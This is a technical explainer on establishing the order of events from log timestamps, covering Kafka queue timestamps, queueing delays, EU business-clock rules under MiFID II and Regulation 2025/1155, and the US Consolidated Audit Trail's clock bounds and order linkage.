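If the sender reads its clock before the message leaves and the receiver reads its clock after the message arrives, a receipt time earlier than the send time is evidence of clock error. This doesn't hold if the sender's program sends the message first and timestamps its log entry afterwards, because a quick receiver may already have logged the arrival. In the cancelled order case, the investigator therefore has to ask B's operator exactly when B's software reads the clock for a "sent" entry.

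The recording point can also change from one entry to the next. The Secureworks platform stores the time of the event and the time the log arrived in separate fields, but when it can't extract a usable timestamp from an entry, it uses the arrival time as the event time. If an analyst sorts by event time, these entries will appear too late by however long they took to arrive. The analyst needs to compare the two fields to find them.

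### The several times of one queued action

A queue lets one program hand work to another without waiting for it to be done. A log could record at least five different times for an action that passes through a queue, and T's log has only two.

| Moment | In the cancelled order | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Creation: B sends the call | b2, 10:00:01 | B's |
| Enqueueing: the call enters the queue | t1, 10:00:00.850 | T's |
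| Delivery: a worker program takes the call | no entry | |
| Execution: the worker places the order | t2, 10:00:03.400 | T's |
| Log ingestion: the entry reaches a log store | no entry | |

The missing delivery time matters to the buyer because a cancellation that might remove a waiting call may be too late once a worker has taken it. The 2.55 seconds between enqueueing and execution may include time both before and after a worker took the call. "Execution" is also ambiguous, because T could have logged either the start or the completion of the work.

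Kafka, a widely used open-source messaging system, can discard one of these times. Programs called producers send messages to a server called a broker, which appends them to a log that consumers read. Each message has one timestamp field. Apache Kafka's *KIP-32 Add timestamps to Kafka message*, the design document that introduced the field, lets the operator choose between creation time, which the producer sets, and append time, which the broker sets. If the operator chooses append time, the broker overwrites the producer's timestamp with its own, and the creation time is lost unless the producer also wrote it in the body of the message.

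Kafka's designers considered storing both timestamps but decided against it, partly because the two would add 16 bytes to every message and partly because they didn't want to expose the append time to users. The two timestamps would take up 16 megabytes per million messages, which seems small if they help an investigator, but Kafka wasn't designed for investigations.

The broker sets append times, so they don't include any delay before a message reached it. When the producer compresses several messages into a batch, the broker gives them all the same append time. Creation times come from the producer's clock or whatever value its software supplies, and may not increase from one message to the next.

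According to Apache Kafka's *Topic Configs*, a message's timestamp is its creation time by default. The broker rejects a message whose timestamp is more than an hour ahead of its own clock, but by default it accepts timestamps up to about 292 million years old. It therefore accepts messages from a producer whose clock is 59 minutes fast or several years slow.

Kafka once had no effective limit on future timestamps either. Beyene, Vaidya and Ahmed proposed a separate setting for them and planned the one-hour default for a later version. Engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator, the issue tracker for Wikipedia's software, write that a message dated in the future can stop Kafka from deleting old data until that date has passed, which can fill the disks. They had dealt with most of the problem by setting the date themselves instead of accepting the one client programs sent.

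### Overtaking, retries and batches

Kafka divides a stream of messages into partitions so that several machines can share the work. Within each partition, the broker gives every message an increasing number called an offset. Baeldung, a site for programmers, explains that offsets establish the order of messages within a partition but not across partitions, because partitions receive messages at different rates. The message at offset 500 in one partition may be older or newer than the message at offset 90 in another.

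Kafka offsets record the order in which messages reached a partition, which may differ from the order in which producers created them. DZone's *Introduction to Event Streaming with Kafka and Kafdrop* notes that messages that two producers send at the same time may end up in any order, but every consumer sees them in the same order. It also says that offsets can have gaps, so a missing number does not by itself indicate that somebody deleted a record.

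If an order goes to one partition and its cancellation to another, a consumer may read the cancellation first. Putting both in the same partition fixes the sequence in which they become available, but workers can still finish processing them in reverse. If one worker takes three seconds to process the order and another takes a tenth of a second to process the cancellation, the offsets will correctly show the order first, and the execution log will correctly show the cancellation finishing first. Pulse's *Kafka Ordering Guarantees*, a vendor's guide, recommends a single worker thread for each partition where the processing sequence matters.

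A producer that receives no confirmation normally sends the message again, which can change the order of messages. Apache Kafka's *Producer Configs* describes a case where a producer sends two batches to the same partition without waiting in between. If the first fails and the second succeeds, the retry of the first ends up behind the second. This can happen when the operator has switched off idempotence, a setting meant to prevent repeated writes.

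Retries can also produce duplicates. If the broker stored the message but the confirmation got lost, the retry adds a second copy at a different offset, as Arenadata's *Message delivery guarantees in Kafka* explains. On the consumer's side, when Kafka reassigns a partition to a new worker, that worker starts from the last position its predecessor saved, which may be behind the work already done. According to Pulse, the result looks like duplicated or out-of-order processing.

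Two entries for one order can therefore mean that an agent ordered twice, that it ordered once and the software repeated the message, or that a worker did the same job twice. Timestamps don't distinguish these cases, so the investigator needs an identifier that stays the same when software repeats a message, and a separate number for each attempt. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* warns that systems advertised as delivering each message exactly once may not cover failures in programs outside them, and a tool that places real orders is such a program.

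Log entries also pass through queues. Software that ships logs to a central store often sends them in batches every few seconds. Suppose P exports every five seconds and Q exports each entry immediately. P acts at 12:00:01 and its entry arrives at 12:00:05, while Q acts at 12:00:03 and its entry arrives almost instantly. Sorting by arrival time puts Q first, although P acted two seconds earlier. All the entries in P's batch may also have the same arrival time.

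Heinzl and Nissl point out that a late entry can still have a correct event time. If the log kept that time, sorting by it corrects the order. But the investigator has to know when to stop waiting for entries, because one late entry can overturn a conclusion such as "Q acted without any instruction from P". Heinzl and Nissl recommend specifying a system's limit on how late a record can arrive, if there is one, and treating a conclusion about a period as provisional until no more records from that period can come in.

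Central storage can also destroy the evidence needed for a correction. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an architecture for government logging. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA warned in it about systems that process events on arrival and keep only the processed version. If that processing replaced the original timestamp, nobody can recover it later.

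### How long a message can wait

The simplest model of a queue shows how large these delays can be. Messages arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. One worker handles them in order of arrival at an average rate of μ per second, and the handling times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution.

Let W be the average time a message stays, including its own handling, and L the average number of messages present. A new message finds L messages ahead of it on average, and each takes 1/μ seconds, as does the new one:

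W = (L + 1)/μ

The average number present equals the arrival rate times the average stay, so L = λW. Substituting this gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

With 9 arrivals a second and a worker that can handle 10, the average stay is 1/(10 − 9) = 1 second. Handling takes 0.1 seconds and the rest is waiting. The worker is idle a tenth of the time, so it is not overloaded. At 5 arrivals a second the average stay would be 0.2 seconds, and at 9.9 it would be 10 seconds.

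One second is ten times B's declared clock bound and two hundred times the 5 ms of skew that produced impossible orders in the AI pipeline's logs. Stays in this model also vary widely, with about 10% of messages leaving within a tenth of a second and 5% staying longer than three seconds. If T's queue behaved like this, the 2.55 seconds that B's call spent there would not be unusual, because about one message in thirteen would stay longer.

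Messages that wait in different queues can also come out in the wrong sequence. Suppose an order enters one such queue, and a cancellation enters an identical but independent queue one second later. The cancellation will come out first 18% of the time. Better clocks would measure this reversal more precisely but would not prevent it.

Real queues differ from the model. Evenly spaced arrivals and equal handling times would eliminate the waiting, while bursts of traffic would lengthen it. The model's result is therefore a good reason to measure the actual delay, but it can't replace that measurement.

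### Timestamps that a log must keep apart

A log of queued work needs separate fields for when a message was created, enqueued and delivered, when its execution started and ended, and when the log entry reached the store. If software fills an empty field with a time from another field, or overwrites the creation time with the append time, the investigator cannot tell a slow network from a busy worker.

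Each timestamp field also needs a note of which clock supplied the time, where in the system it was read, and whether it was truncated or rounded. Any conversion should preserve the timestamp's original text, because missing decimals are often the only sign of how coarse it was. Where a queue assigns partitions and offsets, the log should keep those too, along with the message identifier and attempt number. If B's software had simply numbered events as they happened, the investigator might have been able to tell whether the call or the cancellation came first, however coarse the timestamps were.

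## The EU business-clock rules: from MiFID II to the 2026 standard

Since January 2018, EU financial law has set the clock bound and granularity for *business clocks*, the clocks that trading firms use to record orders and trades. It also makes many of these firms show where their timestamps come from. Most general security standards, by contrast, let each organisation choose its own figures for clock accuracy.

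### Why market supervisors compare timestamps

The same share often trades on several venues (exchanges or similar trading systems) at once. Suppose a trader enters large sell orders on venue X without meaning to sell. Other traders see the orders and lower their prices. The first trader then buys cheaply on venue Y and cancels the orders on X. This is a form of manipulation called spoofing. Each venue's log contains only ordinary entries, so to prove the scheme a supervisor has to use timestamps from both venues' clocks to show that the sell orders came before the purchase and the cancellations soon after it.

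The original standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017), is usually called RTS 25. According to its recitals (the opening statements of reasons), supervisors need to reconstruct the whole life of an order across several venues in an accurate sequence. One-second timestamps would be too coarse, because a venue can receive several thousand orders a second. Comparable timestamps also let a supervisor check a trade against market conditions at that moment, and let a data company merge trades from many venues into one published feed, the *consolidated tape*.

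### The old limits and the new ones

The technical standard RTS 25 took effect on 3 January 2018 as part of MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. In 2024, EU lawmakers deleted the directive's article on clocks and put a wider duty into its companion regulation, MiFIR, so RTS 25 needed replacing too. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) consulted on a draft in May 2024 and issued its final report that December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on new and revised technical standards for CTPs* (2024).

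The new rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), adopted in June 2025 and now numbered 2025/1155. According to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025), the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 November 2025, and its clock articles, 11 to 16, apply from 2 March 2026.

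The table compares RTS 25 with Regulation 2025/1155, whose limits for venues and their members are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025).

| Whose clocks | Old clock bound | Old granularity | New clock bound | New granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues with a latency of 1 ms or less | 100 µs | 1 µs | 100 µs | 0.1 µs |
| Slower venues | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |
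| Venue members, high-frequency trading | 100 µs | 1 µs | 100 µs | 0.1 µs |
| Venues and members, human-paced trading | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Venue members, any other trading | 1 ms | 1 ms | no row | no row |
| Systematic internalisers | not named | not named | as for venues | as for venues |
| Publication bodies and tape providers | not named | not named | 1 ms | 1 ms |

High-frequency traders use software that sends orders very rapidly. "Human-paced" here covers voice trading, requests for quotes that a person has to answer or that are made on systems that don't allow algorithmic trading, and individually negotiated trades. For venues and members already covered, the only stricter requirement is that the fastest must record timestamps to one more decimal place.

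A venue's limit depends on its *gateway-to-gateway latency*, the time from when a message reaches the venue's outer gateway to when an acknowledgement leaves it. This includes the work of the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, but not the message's journey between the trader and the venue.

Latency varies from message to message, so ESMA's *Gateway-to-gateway latency* (2016), guidance written for RTS 25, tells venues to use the 99th percentile, the time within which they handle 99% of messages. A venue that answers most messages in 0.3 ms but needs 1.2 ms or more for the slowest 1% therefore counts as slow, and its clock is allowed to be off by more than three times its usual response time. If the venue later installs a faster matching engine that brings its 99th percentile below 1 ms, the tighter limits apply.

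A member's limit depends on how it trades, not on the venue's speed, so a high-frequency trader on a slow venue must keep a clock ten times as accurate as the venue's.

### The row that disappeared

RTS 25 set a 1 ms limit for "any other trading activity" by members, such as a broker's software sending client orders to an exchange at a moderate pace. The table in the annex adopted in 2025 has no row for this category, and neither does the version published in the Official Journal (European Commission, *Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/1155 de la Comisión*, 2025, Spanish text). These members must still synchronise their clocks to UTC, but the table gives no figure for how closely.

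The recitals give no reason for the omission, which may be a drafting slip. The limit for fast venues reads "Increase granularity to 0.1 microseconds or better", which looks like an instruction to the table's editor. In July 2026 the Commission adopted another regulation that amends this annex. According to its Danish text, the European Commission's *Kommissionens delegerede forordning (EU) …/…* (2026), most of the changes apply only from 1 March 2027, but the change to the clock annex applies earlier. An investigator therefore has to check which version of the annex applied on the day of the incident.

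The UK kept its own copy of RTS 25 when it left the EU. The government's legislation website shows the UK version of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) with changes up to 12 May 2026, and that version still has the 1 µs granularity and the 1 ms row for other trading. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can amend the standard through instruments that the website doesn't display. The FCA rulebook's glossary entry, *MiFID RTS 25*, also refers to the UK version of the 2017 regulation.

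A bank that trades in both London and Paris can satisfy both granularity rules by recording times to 0.1 µs. The UK text sets a limit of 1 ms for the bank's slower trading as a venue member, while the EU table published in November 2025 sets no limit for that trading.

### Firms that the new regulation adds

A *systematic internaliser* is a bank or other investment firm that regularly uses its own money to trade with its clients outside a venue. Under the new regulation, it has the same limits as a venue, and these depend on the speed of its system.

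Other additions handle data after a trade. An *approved publication arrangement* publishes trade details on behalf of investment firms, and a *designated publishing entity* is an investment firm responsible for getting its off-venue trades published. Consolidated tape providers then merge the data. All of them must keep their clocks within 1 ms of UTC, except designated publishing entities that are also systematic internalisers, which follow the internalisers' limits. The European Commission justifies the single limit on the grounds that these entities are less closely linked to the original order.

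A tape provider's clock may therefore be ten times less accurate than those of the fastest venues it covers. The provider's arrival times can't establish the order in which the venues executed trades, so users of the tape need the venues' own timestamps. FIA EPTA (2024), which represents firms that trade with their own money, told ESMA that it expects tape providers to pass on these timestamps unchanged.

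### What a tenth of a microsecond proves

Two fast firms can both comply while one clock is 100 µs ahead of UTC and the other is 100 µs behind, a difference of 200 µs. Under the sum-of-bounds rule, with the allowance for truncated timestamps, their timestamps must be at least 200.1 µs apart to prove which event came first. Under the old granularity, the minimum was 201 µs, so the extra decimal place reduced it by less than half a percent.

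The rule gives these gaps for other combinations of firms, if every clock is at its legal limit and every log truncates.

| Clock bound for the earlier event | Clock bound for the later event | Gap needed to prove the order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µs | 100 µs | 200.1 µs |
| 100 µs | 1 ms | 1.1001 ms |
| 1 ms | 100 µs | 2.1 ms |
| 1 ms | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| 1 s | 100 µs | 2.0001 s |
| 1 s | 1 s | 3 s |

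Suppose fast venue X timestamps a sell order 10:00:00.0000000 and fast venue Y timestamps a buy order 10:00:00.0001500. Even if both clocks comply, the buy order may have come first, by about 50 µs. Pairs this close are common on busy venues. If orders reach Y at random, averaging 5,000 a second, there is about a 63% chance that one arrives within 200 µs after any given event on X.

The tape for shares has to compare such timestamps continually. It publishes the best bid and offer across Europe with the latest of the contributing venues' timestamps. If the two orders above were the best offer and the best bid, the tape would publish Y's timestamp, even though X's order might be more recent.

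Timestamps show the order of sending and receipt more reliably when firms are further apart. Light takes about 200 µs to travel 40 km through optical fibre. If two high-frequency trading firms are more than 40 km apart, and both keep their clocks within the limit and timestamp messages at the network card, no message between them should appear to arrive before it was sent. But many high-frequency traders keep their computers in the same building as the exchange, where messages travel a much shorter distance and the timestamps can put receipt before sending.

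The extra digit is more useful within a single system, where one clock supplies both timestamps. With 5,000 random orders a second, about 12 pairs a second would share a timestamp at a granularity of 1 µs, but only about one pair would at 0.1 µs. This matters on an exchange that ranks orders at the same price by time of arrival. The extra digit doesn't help if the venue has several gateways, each with its own clock, because each clock may be 100 µs out in either direction.

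### Showing that a clock follows UTC

The 200 µs figure assumes that both clocks are off by the maximum the law allows. If both firms can prove that their clocks were within 20 µs of UTC, a gap of just over 40 µs is enough to establish which event came first, so good evidence about each clock lets a supervisor order events that are closer together.

Article 11 requires firms to synchronise their clocks to UTC, either from the timing centres listed by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures or from satellites with any offset removed. GPS time has been 18 seconds ahead of UTC since 2017, so receivers have to subtract the difference. A time source that smears a leap second over 24 hours would put a fast firm in breach, because it moves away from UTC by about 11.6 µs every second. The firm's clock would be more than 100 µs out within nine seconds of the start of the smear.

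Article 16 requires venues and their members to maintain a system of *traceability to UTC*, which in practice means a documented chain from the clock that timestamps an order back to an official source. For example, if a satellite receiver is within 0.1 µs of UTC, the network that distributes its time adds up to 5 µs of error, and the server's own clock adds up to 20 µs, then the server is within 25.1 µs of UTC. Firms must document the system's design, functioning and specifications, and review its compliance at least once a year.

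Firms must also identify the exact point where the system applies a timestamp and show that this point stays the same. The regulation doesn't prescribe the point, so one firm could timestamp incoming messages at the network card and another in the application. In the earlier example of agents P and Q, those two points were 34 ms apart on Q's computer, which is 340 times the clock bound for fast firms. A supervisor can see from the documentation that the two firms' timestamps mark different moments, but she still needs to know how long the message took to travel between the two points.

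EU rules also define what the timestamp represents for trades outside a venue. According to a text circulated by the Council of the European Union, it is the time when the parties agree on the price, quantity and certain other details. A dealer who agrees a trade by phone and types it in a minute later therefore has to enter the time of the agreement.

The duties in Article 16 apply to venues and their members. The article doesn't mention systematic internalisers, publication bodies or tape providers, which must keep their clocks within a bound but don't have the same duty to document how they do it. None of the clock articles requires a firm to store the measured clock error with each record, so if a clock goes wrong in April and the firm's review is in December, a supervisor investigating a trade in May needs the time program's log from the day of the trade.

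The provider of the tape for shares and exchange-traded funds distributes part of its revenue to venues that supply data, and it can suspend payments to a venue that fails to meet the clock rules. Suspension for late or faulty data requires at least three consecutive days of problems affecting at least 10% of a day's volume, but the clock criterion has no such minimum.

The provider would have trouble detecting a small breach from the data alone. Venues must deliver data on trades and orders within 50 ms 95% of the time, so an extra 200 µs of clock error would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in delivery time.

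### Seven decimals in the log, six on the tape

A fast venue has to record times to a tenth of a microsecond, which takes seven decimal places, but the format for data sent to the tape has only six. In an answer published on 1 April 2026, ESMA (2026) said that a venue complies if it sends at least six decimals in the standard date format, so the seventh is optional.

If the tape leaves out the seventh digit, two orders half a microsecond apart in the venue's log may have the same timestamp there. Anyone who needs their exact order has to check the venue's records. The missing digit makes almost no difference when comparing events between venues, since their clocks may disagree by 2,000 times the smallest step that digit can show.

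### Cost, feasibility and the speed of trading

The industry disagreed about how strict the new limits should be. AFME (2024), a trade association for banks, sent ESMA a redraft with looser limits for systematic internalisers and designated publishing entities. It proposed a one-second limit for voice trading and for every request for a quote, including requests that software answers automatically. For their other trading, the limit would be 1 ms in shares and similar instruments and one second in all other instruments. AFME also wanted the limits for approved publication arrangements to depend on the type of trading.

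FIA EPTA supported the finer granularity and saw no reason to give fast systematic internalisers looser limits than equally fast venues. Its members had less to lose than the banks, since the burden on internalisers would fall mainly on the members' competitors.

The European Commission responds to the objection about cost by setting each limit according to the activity. Its recitals state that firms should not bear unnecessary costs, and that greater accuracy may be neither useful nor feasible for some kinds of trading. Systematic internalisers therefore have a one-second limit for voice trading and for quotes that need a human response, as AFME wanted. The Commission did not extend this limit to automated quotes, and it kept the flat 1 ms limit for publication bodies.

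The 100 µs limit now looks achievable without a private timing network. Amazon's reported error bounds for its rented servers are within it, with either PTP or NTP. Google's design target would meet only the limit for slower trading, and the Azure host clocks tested in 2025 would have met neither limit. A firm that rents servers can comply, but it has to check what the provider offers and monitor the clocks' accuracy.

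The case for one-second limits is strongest when people are slow to record their actions. If a dealer takes 20 seconds to enter a phone trade and has to estimate when the client agreed to it, a microsecond clock does not make the record more accurate. Venues for this kind of trading also seldom have many events in the same second, so finer timestamps would help put few of them in order.

The argument is weaker when a slow party deals with a fast one, because the less accurate clock largely determines whether anyone can prove which event came first. Suppose a client phones a bank with a large order for a share, and the bank's high-frequency software buys the same share for the bank's own account. The order is timestamped 10:00:00 and the purchase 10:00:01.5000000. If the bank knew about the order when it bought, it may have exploited its client. But the phone desk's clock is allowed to be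 off by up to one second and its timestamps record only whole seconds, so the two timestamps would have to be at least 2.0001 seconds apart to prove that the client called first. Even if the bank complied with every clock rule, the supervisor could not tell from the timestamps which came first.

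## The US Consolidated Audit Trail: loose clocks and linked records

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the fall temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), responded by ordering a single database of orders and trades, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC published its proposal, Rule 613, a month after the crash (*Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2010) and made the rule final in 2012 (*Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2012).

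Rule 613 required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees brokers, to write a joint plan for the database. The SEC (2016) published that plan for comment in May 2016, with an economic analysis of the records then available to investigators. Each exchange kept its own audit trail, and FINRA collected order reports from its members in a system called OATS. Brokers generally took two to four weeks to supply further trade records on request, and one common type of record gave times only to the second. Most brokers had to keep their clocks within one second of official time, but the options exchange NYSE Arca allowed its traders three seconds, so the order of two events could be uncertain even when their timestamps were almost six seconds apart.

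### The clock bounds

The CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* gives the current bounds. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (µs) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) atomic clock, which stays within nanoseconds of UTC. Brokers must keep theirs within 50 ms. The bound is one second for clocks used only for manual events, such as an order taken by phone, and for brokers' clocks used only to time allocations, in which a broker divides a bulk purchase among client accounts.

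The sum-of-bounds rule gives these minimum gaps, before any allowance for granularity.

| Clocks compared | Sum of the bounds |
|---|---|
| Two exchanges | 200 µs |
| An exchange and a broker | 50.1 ms |
| Two brokers | 100 ms |
| A manual desk and an exchange | 1.0001 s |
| Two manual desks | 2 s |

A high-frequency trading firm registered as a broker has the same 50 ms clock tolerance as any other broker, which is 500 times the EU bound for such firms.

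FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017) applies the brokers' bounds to FINRA's members. The tolerance covers three sources of error: the difference between the NIST clock and the broker's clock, the transmission delay from the time source, and the drift of the broker's clock. Read literally, the first is the clock's whole offset, so the other two are counted twice. An older NYSE Arca rule, which the SEC quotes, avoids this double counting because its first item is the difference between the official standard and the *time provider's* clock. If the provider is within 1 ms of NIST and the delay adds an error of up to 9 ms, the broker's clock may drift by 40 ms before the next correction.

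A clock that runs 3.7 ppm slow, as in one of Amazon's sample readings, would drift by those 40 ms in three hours, and the main US trading session lasts six and a half hours. This is presumably why FINRA requires brokers to synchronise their clocks before the market opens and to check them during the day.

Brokers must log the time and result of each synchronisation and each instance of a clock drifting beyond its tolerance, and keep the log for five years. They must also certify periodically that their clocks comply. They report violations to FINRA and to the company that runs the database, but only above thresholds set by the plan's operating committee, so a brief violation may appear only in the broker's own log.

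Keeping a log of clock checks is probably the most useful of these duties for an investigator, and the EU clock articles contain no equivalent. If a broker's log shows its clock within 2 ms of NIST at the checks before and after a disputed trade, a supervisor can argue that the clock's error at the time of the trade was at most 2 ms plus an allowance for drift, rather than the 50 ms the rule allows.

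### How finely brokers record the time

Brokers must record times at least to the millisecond, and must report finer timestamps if their systems use them. Manual events need timestamps only to the second. SEC relief that runs to 2030 lets firms truncate timestamps finer than a nanosecond to the nanosecond. Investigators lose nothing from the truncation, since even the exchanges' clocks are allowed an error of 100 microseconds, or 100,000 nanoseconds.

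The SEC expected little benefit from timestamps finer than a millisecond when brokers' clocks could be 100 ms apart. It also noted that the 2016 plan gave no method for ordering events with identical timestamps. B's two disputed entries in the cancelled order have this problem.

### How reports join into the life of one order

The CAT relies on order identifiers as well as clocks. Every firm that handles an order reports its own identifier for it, and a firm that receives the order from another firm also reports the sender's identifier. The plan processor, the company that runs the database, follows these identifiers from firm to firm and replaces them with a single one for the whole order. The plan's name for this method is the "daisy chain".

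The SEC illustrates it with an order that passes from one broker to a second and then to an exchange. The table below follows such an order, with invented identifiers and times. Broker A's clock is 40 ms fast, broker B's is 30 ms slow, and exchange C's is exact, so all three comply. Each message takes 1 ms to arrive.

| Event, in the real order | Firm's own identifier | Sender's identifier | Timestamp |
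|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts the customer's order | A-17 | | 10:00:00.040 |
| A sends it to B | A-17 | | 10:00:00.045 |
| B receives it | B-52 | A-17 | 09:59:59.976 |
| B sends it to C | B-52 | | 09:59:59.980 |
| C receives it | C-88 | B-52 | 10:00:00.011 |
| C executes it | C-88 | | 10:00:00.012 |

Sorted by timestamp, these reports would show the exchange executing the order 28 ms before the customer placed it. But B's receipt carries the identifier A-17 and C's receipt carries B-52, so all six reports belong to one order. Each handover is a message edge, and no firm can pass on or execute an order it hasn't received, so only one sequence is possible. The sequence would be just as clear if the clocks were only accurate to within a second of official time.

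Such a chain can also help to order events outside it. Suppose A's own trading desk, which uses the same clock as A's order system, decided to buy at 10:00:00.043 by that clock, and a stranger's sell order reached C just after B's message, at 10:00:00.0115. The desk decided before the stranger's order arrived, although the timestamps suggest the reverse, because the desk decided before A sent the customer's order to B, and the stranger's order reached C after the customer's did. The links also reveal the clock error. A sent the customer's order before C received it, yet A's timestamp is 34 ms later, so A's clock must have been more than 34 ms ahead of C's.

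AI agents that pass tasks to one another could carry identifiers in the same way. But the method works only if every firm reports, and reports the right identifier. OATS didn't fully meet either condition. Brokers outside FINRA didn't report to it, and in 2014 they sent 48% of the orders that went directly to alternative trading systems, which match buyers and sellers outside the exchanges. After three major updates to OATS, 3.12% of reports of orders sent to exchanges had no matching exchange order, and 2.44% of reports of orders sent between firms had no matching receipt. FINRA asked members to correct contradictions within their own reports, but it had no process for resolving a mismatch between two firms.

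The CAT covers all brokers, and the plan processor checks the links between firms as well as each firm's own data. Under the 2016 plan, reports were due by 8 a.m. the next day, the first checks by noon, and corrections by 8 a.m. on the fifth day. The plan allowed an initial error rate of 5%, which was to fall to 1% one year after each group of firms began reporting. A valid identifier copied from the wrong order could join two unrelated histories, which is more dangerous than the visible gap left by a missing identifier.

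Allocations are a weak point. A broker that buys shares at several prices for several clients could favour some of them when it divides the purchase, so the time of the allocation is important evidence. The plan requires brokers to report each allocation and its time, but not to link it to a particular order or execution. The supervisor has to infer that link from the accounts, quantities and prices, and the clock used for the allocation time may be a second out.

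### The dispute over 50 milliseconds

Linkage doesn't show the sequence of events in separate orders unless a chain connects them, and much market manipulation consists of separate orders. Spoofing across two exchanges, for example, creates two order histories with no message between them. Linking both to the same customer shows who acted, but investigators still need timestamps to tell which event came first.

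CNA recalls that Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, called the CAT a potential "Hubble Telescope" for securities markets when the SEC adopted it in 2016. But she objected that a clock tolerance of 50 ms would let regulators sequence only about 8% of unrelated equity trades.

Her figure corresponds to the 7.84% in the SEC notice of May 2016. SEC staff took market messages for listed shares from the five trading days of 15 to 19 June 2015, and for listed options from 15 June alone. The messages included new orders, changes, cancellations and quote updates as well as trades, so the 8% is a share of all these events and not only of trades. The staff then made the following calculation:

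1. They sorted each day's messages by the exchanges' timestamps.
2. For each event, they measured the time since the last event in the same security on any other venue, and the time until the next one.
3. They took the shorter of the two times.
4. They counted the event as sequenceable if that time was at least twice the clock bound.

The staff repeated the count for several bounds and estimated what each would cost brokers. For bounds tighter than 50 ms, the table shows the added cost relative to the 50 ms bound.

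| Clock bound | Share events sequenced | Option events sequenced | Set-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.31% | 6.97% | | |
| 50 ms | 7.84% | 18.83% | $268 million | $25 million |
| 5 ms | 16.51% | 35.54% | + $229 million | + $38 million |
| 1 ms | 22.08% | 50.70% | + $446 million | + $50 million |
| 100 µs | 42.47% | 78.42% | + $688 million | + $106 million |

The SEC considered its percentages too high because the data left out hidden orders, orders on alternative trading systems and everything that happened inside brokers before an order reached an exchange. Including those events would shorten the gaps between events. The calculation also ignores timestamp granularity, which hardly matters at 50 ms but matters a great deal at 100 µs. At 100 µs, if the earlier timestamp records only whole milliseconds, the gap must be 1.2 ms rather than 0.2 ms to establish the order.

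In other respects the 8% makes the clocks look worse than they are. An event passes the test only if it is far enough from both the event before it and the event after it. Suppose three events occur on different venues at 0, 60 and 500 ms. With a 50 ms bound the first two fail, because they are only 60 ms apart, yet both certainly came before the third. The 8% is therefore not the share of *pairs* of events that regulators can order. If a supervisor wants to know whether one order preceded another, and their timestamps are half a second apart, 50 ms clocks are good enough. Stein's figure is a fair measure for someone who wants to replay the whole market in sequence, as after a flash crash.

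"Unrelated" here means only that the events took place on different venues. Some of them may belong to the same order, and linkage could put those in sequence.

Applying 50 ms to every clock causes the largest distortion. The plan as filed in 2016 set one bound for everyone, but Nasdaq had already stated that exchanges trading its securities kept their clocks within 100 µs, and a survey of the exchanges found an average error of 36 µs. The plan now requires exchanges to stay within 100 µs, and most of the events in the SEC's data took place on exchanges. For comparisons between exchanges, the 42.47% in the bottom row is therefore a better guide than the 8%.

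This also weakens the table as an argument about brokers, because the benefits in it come mainly from exchange events, which already had accurate timestamps, while the costs are those of improving brokers' clocks. The data included off-exchange trades that brokers reported, but not the moments when brokers accepted orders and passed them on. The figures therefore don't show how much more a supervisor could prove if brokers' clocks were ten times better.

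Brokers had reason to object to the cost. In an industry survey, 39% of respondents allowed their clocks to be more than 50 ms out, so the 50 ms bound already required many firms to improve. Of the firms that described their technology, 36% had none that could do better than 50 ms, and some said desktop computers would be a problem. Record-keeping would also grow. One firm logged 86,000 clock events a day and expected to log 35 million under the proposed bound.

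The totals in the table are much less reliable than they look, though. The SEC assumed that 171 brokers would pay the full cost of synchronising their own clocks, and that the other 1,629 would rely on outside service companies. For each of the 1,629, it still counted a quarter of one employee's year for a 50 ms bound and a full year for 100 µs, at $424,350 a year. That difference in staff time accounts for about $518 million of the extra $688 million. Yet the SEC also wrote that most such brokers use the service company's servers and would not directly bear the cost of synchronisation. It called its estimates an upper bound for a rule that tightened only some clocks.

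The SEC asked whether to take a cheaper course and set tighter bounds only for systems that handle time-sensitive events, such as those that accept, route or execute orders electronically. It had no data to identify these systems or estimate the savings. The current rules set tighter bounds for exchanges than for brokers, but among brokers' systems they separate only manual and allocation clocks from the rest.

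The SEC also asked whether firms could save money by logging only the clock checks that led to a correction. It expected this to lose little useful information, because a check with no correction doesn't help anyone sequence events. But if such a check records the measured error, it can support a much tighter bound on the clock's error than 50 ms.

### Synchronising to the exchange's own clock

Some trading firms want far more accurate clocks than the rules require. In February 2026 the exchange Cboe BZX filed a rule change, published by the SEC (2026), to introduce an optional "Clock Service". Subscribers connect to the exchange through a dedicated port and synchronise their main clock with the exchange's. The service uses White Rabbit, an extension of PTP that can synchronise clocks to within a nanosecond. MIAX Emerald, an options exchange, already had a similar service.

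Cboe's reason is that firms and exchanges usually take their time from separate satellite receivers, which may differ by about 30 nanoseconds, with further differences inside each firm's network. This skew distorts the travel times firms measure for their orders, and a shared clock removes nearly all of the skew. Subscribers pay for the service to make their trading faster, but Cboe says they may also use it for surveillance and to check their compliance with clock rules.

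A shared clock makes events easier to order for the same reason a single machine does: its offset cancels out. A supervisor who could establish that a broker was using the service, and that the broker's internal clocks followed the signal, could order events at the broker and the exchange that were microseconds apart. With the legal bounds alone, the supervisor could order only events more than 50 ms apart.

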